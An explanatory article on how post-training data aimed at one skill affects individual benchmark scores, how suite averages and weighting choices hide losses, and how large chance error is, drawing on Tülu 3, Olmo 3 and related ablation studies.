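# Hidden tradeoffs across evaluation suites when post-training targets specific skills

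## Post-training, benchmark suites and the size of a point

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents, and gains most of its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training after that. It teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and developers also use it to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics or programming.

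Much of this work involves deciding whether to keep a dataset aimed at a single skill, such as mathematics. A team adds the dataset to a post-training recipe that works, retrains the model with everything else unchanged (an experiment called an ablation), and runs the old and new versions through the same tests. The team might then have to decide based on a one-point rise in the average score, where a point means one percentage point, as from 60% to 61%.

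The average can rise even if some scores fall, because it combines the target benchmark, which tests the skill that the new data is meant to improve, with non-target benchmarks, which test everything else. The rise may also be luck. A team decides many times whether to keep a change before the model is finished, each time starting from what it accepted before, so small mistakes can accumulate.

### Three kinds of training data

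Developers now commonly post-train models with three methods in sequence: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Data for a skill can enter at each stage, in a different form for each method. Two openly documented projects, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) and its newer relative *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025), use all three methods in that order.

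Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For mathematics, a pair might be a word problem and a worked solution. Training adjusts the model so that each token of the solution (a word or a fragment of one) becomes more probable given the text before it. People write some of these answers, and stronger models write many. Lambert and colleagues, for example, kept existing answers from humans and leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones where a prompt had no answer or only one from a weak model. The model imitates the answers fairly indiscriminately, so it learns their layout, length and tone along with the mathematics.

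Preference tuning takes in a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. The older way of using such data has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer A and a dispreferred answer B, it minimises this training loss:

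−log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ] )

π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and σ returns one half. Training then reduces the loss by making A more probable relative to B than it was in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that the more wrong the model's implied ranking of the two answers is, the more weight the update gives that pair.

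The label can come from a language model instead of a person, as in Tülu 3. For the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the dispreferred one from a much smaller model of the same family, without using a judge. They reasoned that a clear gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no example answers to imitate, only prompts and a way to check the results, such as the correct final number or a set of tests for a computer program. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues used 1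 and 0 for mathematics, and for code they tried both an all-or-nothing reward and the share of tests passed. They left out the drift penalty to allow larger changes to the model. The method is limited to results that a program can check, which excludes qualities such as the tact of a condolence letter.

### Benchmarks, averages and suites

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a rule for grading the answers. In the simplest case, each answer earns 1 or 0, and the score is the mean, or the share of questions the model got right.

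Six benchmarks recur throughout the post-training literature. GSM8K (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) contains grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*) contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions that run correctly. IFEval (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. AlpacaEval tests open-ended chat by having a language model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, so its score is a win rate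 rather than an accuracy.

A benchmark score depends on the grading rule as well as the questions. An IFEval prompt can contain several instructions, and Zhou and colleagues measure success either per prompt or per instruction. They also grade either strictly or loosely, where loose grading allows for things like stray formatting marks or an introductory line. One set of answers therefore yields four IFEval scores. On HumanEval, some developers allow one attempt at each problem, while others, including Lambert and colleagues, allow ten and count the problem as solved if any attempt works. A score means little without these settings, and two models' scores are comparable only if the settings match.

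An evaluation suite is a fixed set of benchmarks that a team runs on every candidate model, and the suite average is the mean of the scores, usually with equal weights. Lambert and colleagues weight the twelve entries in the main Tülu 3 suite equally. Equal weighting is still a choice about what matters. HumanEval has 164 problems and the MATH test set has 5,000, so one HumanEval problem moves the average about thirty times as far as one MATH problem. The suite also contains HumanEval+, which applies stricter tests to the same programming problems, so the same 164 problems determine a sixth of the average.

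As a team repeatedly uses the same suite to make decisions, the suite gradually becomes a less reliable measure of skill. The team keeps the datasets that helped on those particular questions, under those particular grading rules. Some of the improvement will be real skill, and some will be a good fit to the quirks of the tests. Careful developers therefore use a development suite to choose data and settings, and run a separate held-out suite once, on the final models. Lambert and colleagues did not look at their held-out scores during development, so that they could later see how far their choices had overfitted to the development suite. Their two suites test the same skills with different questions. For IFEval, which has 25 kinds of instruction, they wrote a held-out counterpart with 52 new kinds. Ettinger and colleagues made a similar split for long documents, with one benchmark for development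 and another held out. If a team looks at the held-out scores and then adjusts its data, the held-out tests become part of the development suite.

The separation matters all the more because targeted data often closely resembles the target benchmark. GSM8K and MATH each come with about 7,500 training problems in addition to the test problems. Lambert and colleagues used both training sets for reinforcement learning in Tülu 3, together with about 15,000 prompts whose instructions follow IFEval's categories. This is legitimate because the test questions stay out of the training data, but keeping them out takes some work. The team searched its training prompts for runs of eight tokens that also appear in a test question, and treated the question as leaked if such runs from a single training example covered more than half of it. This search finds copies and near-copies but can easily miss a paraphrase.

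### How large is one point?

A point is between one and two problems on HumanEval and fifty problems on MATH. To judge whether a one-point change deserves attention, a developer needs to know how much a score would move by chance alone. Two quantities from elementary statistics describe this variation.

The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For answers graded 1 or 0, with a share p correct, it equals sqrt(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

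The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, here in the benchmark score. Averaging over more questions makes it smaller, in proportion to the square root of their number. For a score p on N questions:

standard error = sqrt(p(1−p)/N)

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, p is 0.5, p(1−p) is 0.25, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0025. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the result is compatible with a true ability from about 40% to 60%.

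A score of 50 out of 100 has an error even if nobody miscounted, because the questions are a sample from a much larger pool that the benchmark's makers could have drawn on. Developers rarely care about those exact 100 questions. They care about the skill, and another equally good sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this argument formally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates it with two models that each answer every question the same way every time. One gets 50 of 100 right and the other gets 52. The standard deviation of the count is 5 questions, so a gap of 2 is quite ordinary and is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

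The same formula gives a rough scale for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test questions | Questions in one point | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.6 | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 5.4 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | about 10 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

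These figures hold if each question gets one answer, graded right or wrong, and the questions are independent. They give the error in one model's score. The error in the difference between two models' scores also depends on how often the two succeed and fail on the same questions. The table is still a reason to avoid hasty conclusions, because halving a standard error takes four times as many questions, and at a score of 50% a benchmark needs 2,500 questions to bring it down to one point.

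The team with the mathematics dataset therefore still doesn't know whether the extra point is a real gain, whether the training made performance worse elsewhere, or whether the suite could have detected such a decline.

Judging whether the gain is real requires knowing the chance error in the comparison and how many comparisons the team has made. Suppose the team tries twenty datasets that have no effect, and each measured change has an independent chance error with a standard error of one point. The best of the twenty will show, on average, an apparent gain of nearly two points, and a team that ignores the other nineteen results will mistake this for a real improvement.

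A suite's average score does not show losses on individual benchmarks. In a suite of twelve benchmarks, the mean rises by one point when the scores rise by a net total of twelve. That could be a twelve-point gain on GSM8K with every other score unchanged, or a combined gain of thirty points on GSM8K and MATH with a combined loss of eighteen on the other ten benchmarks. Which result is better depends on what the model is for.

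Reading every individual score would reveal these tradeoffs only if the suite tested the skills users care about, with enough questions on each. Lambert and colleagues included 100,000 prompts from a multilingual collection in their supervised data, but none of the twelve entries in their development suite specifically tests languages other than English. A later dataset could have undone much of the gain from those prompts with little change in the suite average. The suite does test programming, but a real loss of two points on HumanEval is about three problems, which is less than one standard error at a score of 90%.

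## What targeted training data does to individual benchmarks

In published ablations, adding training data for one skill usually raises the target score a lot, often by ten points or more. Most non-target scores move by a point or two in either direction, and occasionally one drops by five or ten. However, the losses depend heavily on what else the model trains on, and most of the results appear to come from a single training run per dataset.

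### Building a mixture one skill at a time

Tülu 3 (2024) shows step by step how a team assembles targeted data. Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1, an openly available model, on the data from their previous project. They compared the result with the best models of the time to see which skills lagged. For each of those skills, they collected public datasets, used language models to write new examples, and dropped some lower-quality older data.

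They then built separate mixtures for each skill, trained models on them, and kept the mixture that gave the best score on that skill, ignoring every other test. The specialised models gave them an estimate of the highest score they could expect on each skill with the data they had.

Next they combined the skill mixtures and, over several rounds, added or removed datasets to help skills that still lagged and cut down some of the largest datasets. They also deleted training data that overlapped with test questions, which slightly lowered performance. The final mixture contained 939,344 prompts, about 334,000 of them for mathematics.

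One drawback of working in this order is that the team selects each dataset for its effect on the skill it targets. The team sees its effects on other skills only after combining the datasets, when it is hard to tell which one caused a change. Removal experiments are one way to find out.

### Taking a dataset out of a finished mixture

Once the mixture was final, Lambert and colleagues took out one group of data at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. For each group, the table gives the score with the complete mixture minus the score without that group.

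| Benchmark | Score with complete mixture | Effect of mathematics data | Effect of WildChat | Effect of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | +12.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| MATH | 31.5 | +8.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | +2.2 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | +0.4 | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | −0.4 | −2.1 | +18.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
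| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 67.9 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −0.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.3 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Suite average | 60.1 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.1 |

With the mathematics data, GSM8K rises from 64.1 to 76.2 and MATH from 23.5 to 31.5. Of the ten non-target scores, five rise and five fall. The largest loss is on BBH, from 68.9 to 67.9, and only IFEval moves by more than a point.

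The training mixture includes 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Ten of the twelve scores are higher with WildChat than without it, and AlpacaEval rises the most, from 7.5 to 12.4. The main exception is the safety score, which falls from 95.2 to 93.1.

The safety data raise the safety score from 74.7 to 93.1 and change every other score by less than two points. Lambert and colleagues concluded that safety data are largely independent of the rest of the mixture. The two mathematics scores are slightly lower with the safety data and the two coding scores are slightly higher, but changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

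The comparison slightly overstates how much the datasets help. The complete mixture's scores come from the best of five training runs, which tends to widen the gap between it and the other models. Lambert and colleagues don't say how many runs they did for the models with data missing, so each is probably a single run. Removing the mathematics data also shrinks the mixture by about a third, so that model probably trained for fewer steps.

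A more serious limitation is that each group of data was part of a mixture that also held examples for every other skill in the suite, and those examples can keep the other scores from falling. The experiment shows the effect of mathematics data in a large, balanced mixture, and the effect might differ in a smaller or narrower one.

Some losses also build up with no obvious cause. When the team trained on larger and larger samples of the whole mixture, the average score kept improving but the TruthfulQA score fell. None of the three data groups in the table explains the drop, since TruthfulQA is higher with WildChat and with the safety data, and only 0.3 points lower with the mathematics data.

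### Adding a dataset to a small mixture

Ettinger and colleagues worked in the other direction for Olmo 3. For the models that reason at length before answering, they took a base mix of 100,000 worked examples from a public reasoning dataset. They then added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time. They trained each combination on a checkpoint of OLMo 2, the previous generation, and scored it on nine benchmarks, six of which appear here:

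| Training data | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 35.7 | 19.0 | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| + instruction-following persona data | 70.4 | 34.2 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 45.9 |
| + WildChat and similar chat data | 48.8 | 38.5 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 |
| + multilingual data | 39.6 | 30.2 | 54.4 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 41.9 |
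| + safety data | 40.9 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 40.9 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning solutions) | 53.4 | 26.9 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 47.3 |

A language model writes the prompts in the persona data from the viewpoint of an assigned character and includes instructions that a program can check. Adding this data raises the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowers the HumanEval coding score from 35.4 to 25.0, which is 17 fewer problems solved out of 164. Four of the five additions lower the HumanEval score, and SYNTHETIC-2 raises it.

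The persona data may not have damaged the model's programming skill. A real loss of skill should show up on both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, but the persona data lowered the MBPP score by less than a point. The chat data lowered HumanEval by 6.7 points and raised MBPP by 3.7. A change in how the model lays out its answers could lower its score under one test's grading and not the other's.

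The team ran a similar experiment for the Olmo 3 models that answer directly, with a base mix drawn from OLMo 2's more general training data. Instruction-following data raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and lowered HumanEval from 23.2 to 14.6. Mathematics data raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2 and GSM8K from 30.1 to 39.7, but IFEval fell by 7.7 points, BBH by 5.6 and HumanEval by 4.9. The average of the eight benchmarks rose by only 0.3. Oddly, the instruction-following data raised GSM8K more than the mathematics data did, to 42.2.

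Every addition raised IFEval in the reasoning experiment, while every addition except the instruction-following data lowered it in the direct-answer experiment. The most likely reason is that the two experiments started from different base mixes. The reasoning base mix scored only 35.7 on IFEval, so almost any more varied data could help. The general base mix already scored 61.7, and adding 100,000 examples of something else halves the share of whatever data produced that score. A loss after adding data may therefore come from dilution rather than from any harm done by the new examples. Dilution could also explain why mathematics data was associated with a small IFEval gain in Tülu 3's much larger mixture but a clear loss here.

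Ettinger and colleagues do not say how many runs produced either set of scores. All the HumanEval scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they would if one trained model answered each problem once. A proper test is needed to tell whether the ten-point coding loss is larger than chance, but chance is a less likely explanation because instruction-following data lowered HumanEval in both experiments.

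The loss did not obviously carry over to the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues put at least part of every dataset they tested into the final mixture, including about 669,000 coding examples. After supervised fine-tuning on that mixture, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 88.2 on HumanEval+. Small experiments of this kind help show which skills need their own data, but they poorly predict the size of a loss at full scale.

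### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Later training stages also have targets and can move scores in opposite directions. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage. The last two columns come from the same reinforcement learning run. The team released the model after 750 steps, then let training continue to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
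|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

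DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points and lowered the IFEval score by 3.3. Another table by the same team shows an IFEval drop of only 1.4 points, from 83.7 to 82.3, so the size of the loss is uncertain. In the 7-billion-parameter version, AlpacaEval also rose, from 43.9 to 50.6, and IFEval also fell, from 77.9 to 75.9.

Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The extra 1,550 steps raised the score on IFBench, which tests kinds of instruction that IFEval lacks, from 47.6 to 68.1. Over the same steps, the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, back to its level before DPO. The drop was well beyond the variation the team measured when it repeated its evaluations. Most other scores changed little or improved. The safety score rose by almost 15 points, although none of the four categories of training prompt was safety.

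The chat loss is a little surprising because about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, with a language model grading the answers. In the team's earlier experiment on the smaller model, training on instruction-following prompts alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while a mixture of prompts kept both high. AlpacaEval also rose slightly during reinforcement learning in the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Mixing evidently helps, but it didn't prevent the loss in the larger model's longer run.

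The models that answer directly show something similar. During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 23.3 to 57.9 on AIME 2025 but fell from 69.7 to 59.8 on AlpacaEval. The smaller version fell from 20.7 to 14.1 on PopQA. The published scores for the 7-billion-parameter models are averages of three evaluations. Averaging reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but does not show whether a second training run would produce the same results.

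In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning produced smaller changes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores on the three target benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, rose by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points. The other nine scores changed by between −1.7 and +1.0 points. That model's larger loss came a stage earlier, when DPO raised AlpacaEval from 12.4 to 33.5 and MATH from 31.5 to 42.0 but lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score fell by a similar amount, from 94.4 to 89.0. The scores for each stage come from a single finished model.

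The amount of training data matters as well as the kind. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, stopped improving between 75,000 and 100,000 pairs. Scores on a competition mathematics test were still rising when the other two had begun to fall. No single dataset size was best for all three, so the team treated size as another setting to tune.

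### When the target score doesn't rise

Data for a skill can also fail to improve it. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced the code in their reasoning base mix with code from another public collection, HumanEval fell from 35.4 to 22.6 and MBPP from 34.7 to 26.2. In preference tuning, they found that increasing the share of coding prompts lowered coding scores. They attribute this to the answer pairs, whose difference in quality did not always reflect the skill the prompt targeted.

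Fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's own training problems can lower its score on that benchmark. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on MATH's training problems, and its test score fell from 55.8 to 50.0. When they instead used solutions rewritten by a stronger model, the score was 56.6. The way the solutions were written seems to have mattered more than the problems.

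He and colleagues propose a more successful method. A stronger model reviews a smaller model's poor answers, lists the skills the smaller model failed to apply, and selects or writes training problems that need those skills. Selecting problems this way raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH score from 44.0 to 51.5. However, all nine scores in their results are for mathematics, so they would not show a loss in coding or chat.

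Wrong answers in the training data can cause losses that look like a conflict between skills. In *NebulaExp-8B*, ZTE's NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026) removed the 7.1% of 100,000 training examples whose answers failed verification. Instruction following and mathematics both improved, with IFEval rising from 81.15 to 83.36 and AIME 2025 from 22.08 to 29.17. The AIME gain equals about two of the test's 30 questions, averaged over 16 attempts at each, and the team does not report repeating the training. If the result holds up, a developer who sees IFEval fall after adding mathematics data should check the data for errors before concluding that the two skills conflict.

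Training for longer can also turn a gain on the target into a loss. *Piccolo* (Ling, Jiao et al., 2026) develops models that choose among listed options instead of writing text, and follows 341 fixed questions about data processing and agent workflows through two stages of training. The model gained a net 78 correct answers in the earlier stage but lost 13 in the later one, even though the gap between its predicted probabilities and the right answers continued to shrink slightly. A team that watched only the training loss would have thought the skill was still improving.

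### Specialised models and longer training

Benchmark scores change more when a team trains a model heavily for one skill. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for chat and instruction following, and made four specialists from it, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Each specialist combined a frozen copy of the original model's main layers with new ones trained for the skill. The mathematics and code specialists were trained further on documents in their field, then given supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The other two had only supervised fine-tuning.

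Every specialist improved greatly on its target. Mathematics rose from 23.6 to 55.8, code from 11.8 to 50.4, tool use from 25.3 to 46.4 and safety from 51.3 to 94.6. Knowledge scores stayed within half a point of the original in all four. Chat, the average of AlpacaEval and IFEval, fell by 6.4 to 10.8 points in all four. Tool use fell by four to six points in the three specialists not trained on it.

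The specialist data may not have caused all of these changes. Morrison and colleagues mixed general training examples into every specialist's supervised data, and the new layers started from a version of the model without any post-training. A change that appears in all four specialists, such as the fall in chat or the rise of at least 24 points in safety, may well come from this shared setup. The published scores are for one model of each kind, with no mention of repeated runs.

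The ZTE team also trained specialist models from the base version of Qwen3-8B, including one trained only on mathematics, one only on code, and one only on other text. On AIME 2024, the mathematics model scored 42.5 and the code model 33.3. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the mathematics model scored 20.4 and the code model 23.4. The biggest difference was on ZebraLogic, where the model trained on other text scored 63.9 and the mathematics model 26.3. The team cautions that some of the other text may resemble ZebraLogic's puzzles, so it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from general reasoning.

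The losses look much larger when the team compares its models with the released Qwen3-8B, which had its own extensive post-training. On the language section of LiveBench, a broad test suite, the released model scored 45.9, while six models trained on different selections of mathematics data scored between 11.1 and 17.7. This gap shows how far narrow training can fall short of broad training, but not that mathematics data destroyed an ability the base model had. Some of the shortfall is easy to repair. The model trained on the team's main mixture scored 77.1 on IFEval, against 82.6 for the released model, and adding instruction-following examples raised the score to 82.3. *NebulaExp-8B* does not report how many training runs are behind any of these scores.

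Tradeoffs also appear between tests that seem to measure the same skill. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares 95 sources of training tasks for agents by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples from each. The model trained on the best source for repairing bugs in real software scored 32.3 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests that skill, but 6.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The model trained on tasks from a technical support forum scored lower on SWE-Bench Verified, at 13.3, but higher on Terminal-Bench, at 10.9. Each score averages three evaluations. Which source looks better for training "coding agents" therefore depends on the test.

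Ling and colleagues show that benchmark scores can move in opposite directions without any new data. They trained a model on a fixed pool for about a million examples, counting repeats, and tested it at eleven points during training. Its score rose by 0.60 points on a benchmark of data-processing decisions, but fell by 1.29 on a general text benchmark and by 1.69 on a benchmark of decisions about tools and permissions. They call the declines significant degradation, which seems too strong because the gain is three questions out of 500 and the larger loss is five tasks out of 295, all from a single run.

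Another comparison left the model's weights unchanged and only rearranged the input. The text benchmark rose by 1.14 points, while the data-processing benchmark fell by 3.00 points, or 15 questions, a bigger loss than training on a million examples had caused. A team that changes its prompt format along with its training data can therefore mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

Adding a new skill doesn't always visibly lower a model's other scores. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), developers added image-and-text examples to a model's supervised data and found no loss in its text abilities. They repeated the training with image data using three random seeds, so this result is better supported than most of those above. But the comparison uses the mean of 16 text benchmarks, which could hide losses on individual ones.

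## How an average conceals gains and losses

In an equally weighted average of K benchmarks, a change of d points on one benchmark moves the average by d/K points. When several scores change, the average moves by the sum of the changes divided by K:

change in average = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

Averaging over K benchmarks divides the change in each score by K. A six-point loss on one benchmark lowers the average of twelve benchmarks by 0.5 points and the average of fifty by 0.12 points. Adding benchmarks to catch more losses therefore also makes each loss harder to see in the average.

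In an average, gains on some benchmarks can cancel losses on others. If a dataset raises the score on its target benchmark by twelve points and lowers the other eleven scores by one point each, the average still rises by 0.08 points. A team that looks only at the average will keep the dataset, although it made the model worse on eleven of the twelve benchmarks. The mathematics data in one of the Olmo 3 experiments had a fairly similar effect. The average across eight benchmarks rose slightly, although the scores on the six benchmarks other than GSM8K and MATH fell by a combined total of about 15 points.

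### The persona data in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 mixture includes persona data like that in the Olmo 3 experiments, but for three skills. Lambert and colleagues collected about 220,000 such examples for mathematics, 35,000 for Python programming and 30,000 for following checkable instructions. When they removed all of it and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model, the suite average fell from 60.1 to 58.6. The table breaks the difference down by benchmark:

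| Benchmark | Without persona data | With persona data | Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 53.6 | 72.8 | +19.2 | +1.60 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.0 | 81.4 | +2.4 | +0.20 |
| HumanEval | 84.5 | 86.2 | +1.7 | +0.14 |
| MATH | 30.1 | 31.5 | +1.4 | +0.12 |
| PopQA | 29.4 | 29.3 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| MMLU | 62.4 | 62.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| BBH | 68.3 | 67.9 | −0.4 | −0.03 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 76.2 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
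| Safety | 93.9 | 93.1 | −0.8 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 62.2 | 61.3 | −0.9 | −0.08 |
| AlpacaEval | 13.5 | 12.4 | −1.1 | −0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.9 | 46.8 | −2.1 | −0.18 |
| Sum | 702.6 | 721.0 | +18.4 | +1.53 |

With the persona data, four scores rise by a total of 24.7 points and eight fall by a total of 6.3. The net gain is 18.4 points, which raises the average of the twelve scores by 1.53. IFEval alone gains 19.2 points, more than the entire net gain. The average of the other eleven scores falls only from 59.0 to 58.9, although they change by 1.1 points on average, ignoring direction.

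Lambert and colleagues conclude that the persona data improve every skill they target, and they list GSM8K among the scores that drop when the data are removed. In their results, however, GSM8K rises slightly without the data, from 76.2 to 76.8. Mathematics makes up about three quarters of the persona examples, but most of the gain in the average probably comes from the 30,000 instruction-following examples.

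Several of the smaller changes may be noise. The HumanEval gain is about three problems out of 164, whereas the IFEval gain is about 104 prompts out of 541, which is far too many to be chance. None of the eight losses is convincing by itself. The fall in all seven non-target scores is more suggestive, since it would happen by chance only once in 128 times if each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall. But the seven changes come from the same two trained models, and one lucky or unlucky training run can shift many scores together.

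### How the choice of benchmarks sets the weights

Weighting every benchmark equally gives more weight to skills with more benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues sort their twelve benchmark entries into six skills: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, and safety. Knowledge has three entries, so it gets a quarter of the total weight. Safety has one entry, the mean of six tests, so it gets a twelfth. The two coding entries use the same set of problems.

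These weights matter when two models have similar averages. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averages 65.1, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averages 66.5. Qwen's largest leads include those on the two coding entries, 9.2 and 10.5 points. Dropping HumanEval+, so that the coding problems count once, cuts Qwen's overall lead from 1.4 points to 0.6. Averaging within each skill first, then across the six skills, cuts it to 0.4.

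When two models' scores are closer, averaging related benchmarks first can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 80 on HumanEval, 76 on HumanEval+ and 60 on IFEval, while model B scores 76, 72 and 66. Model A has the higher mean, at 72.0 against 71.3. Averaging the two coding scores first puts model B ahead, 70 to 69.

The choice of weights can also change which dataset looks most valuable. The next table shows the results of the Tülu 3 removal experiments averaged in four ways. A positive number means the model does better with the data than without it.

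| Data | Twelve equal entries | Six equal skills | Each safety test as its own entry | Mean change relative to the complete model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.1 | +3.6 | +6.9 | +2.2% |
| Mathematics | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +3.8% |
| Persona | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.5% |
| WildChat | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +4.6% |

WildChat raises the average by 1.2 points when the six safety tests are combined into a single entry. If the suite listed them separately, the gain would nearly disappear for the same model, because WildChat lowers the safety score by 2.1 points and that loss would count six times.

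The last column averages the changes after expressing each as a percentage of the complete model's score on that benchmark. WildChat moves from last place to first. It adds 4.9 points to AlpacaEval, where the complete model scores 12.4, so this change counts as 40%. The safety data add 18.4 points on a benchmark where the complete model scores 93.1, which counts as only 20%.

Relative changes can make an average sound impressive. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports a mean improvement of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 combinations of model and benchmark. According to an appendix, this is an average of relative changes, not a gain in percentage points, and a combination with a low starting score can contribute a great deal to it. A reader who sees only "36%" could easily think the models answer 36 more questions in every hundred correctly.

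Unless a team chooses its weights on purpose, they depend on which benchmarks happened to be available. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) try to remove the accidental weight that comes from near-duplicates. They argue that adding many similar tasks to a suite should not favour the models that are good at those tasks, and they set out conditions for a fair weighting. For instance, every task should keep some weight, near-identical tasks should get nearly equal weights, and adding a copy should affect only the weights of tasks close to it. The suite's designer still has to choose how to measure the similarity between tasks, which takes a good deal of judgement.

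In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested a simple version on 5,371 scores that developers had published for 148 benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks' written descriptions and divided each benchmark's weight by the amount of similar material in the suite, counting the benchmark itself as one. A benchmark unlike any other keeps a weight of one, and two exact copies get half each. They then listed some benchmarks several times with the same scores, which adds no information. This moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with the similarity weights.

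The similarity weights made the ranking more stable but not clearly more accurate. Lin and Lin found that rankings from the two kinds of weights agreed almost equally well with results on held-out benchmarks. Using more benchmarks slightly improved agreement under both. Overlap between tests is therefore a better reason to reweight them than to drop them.

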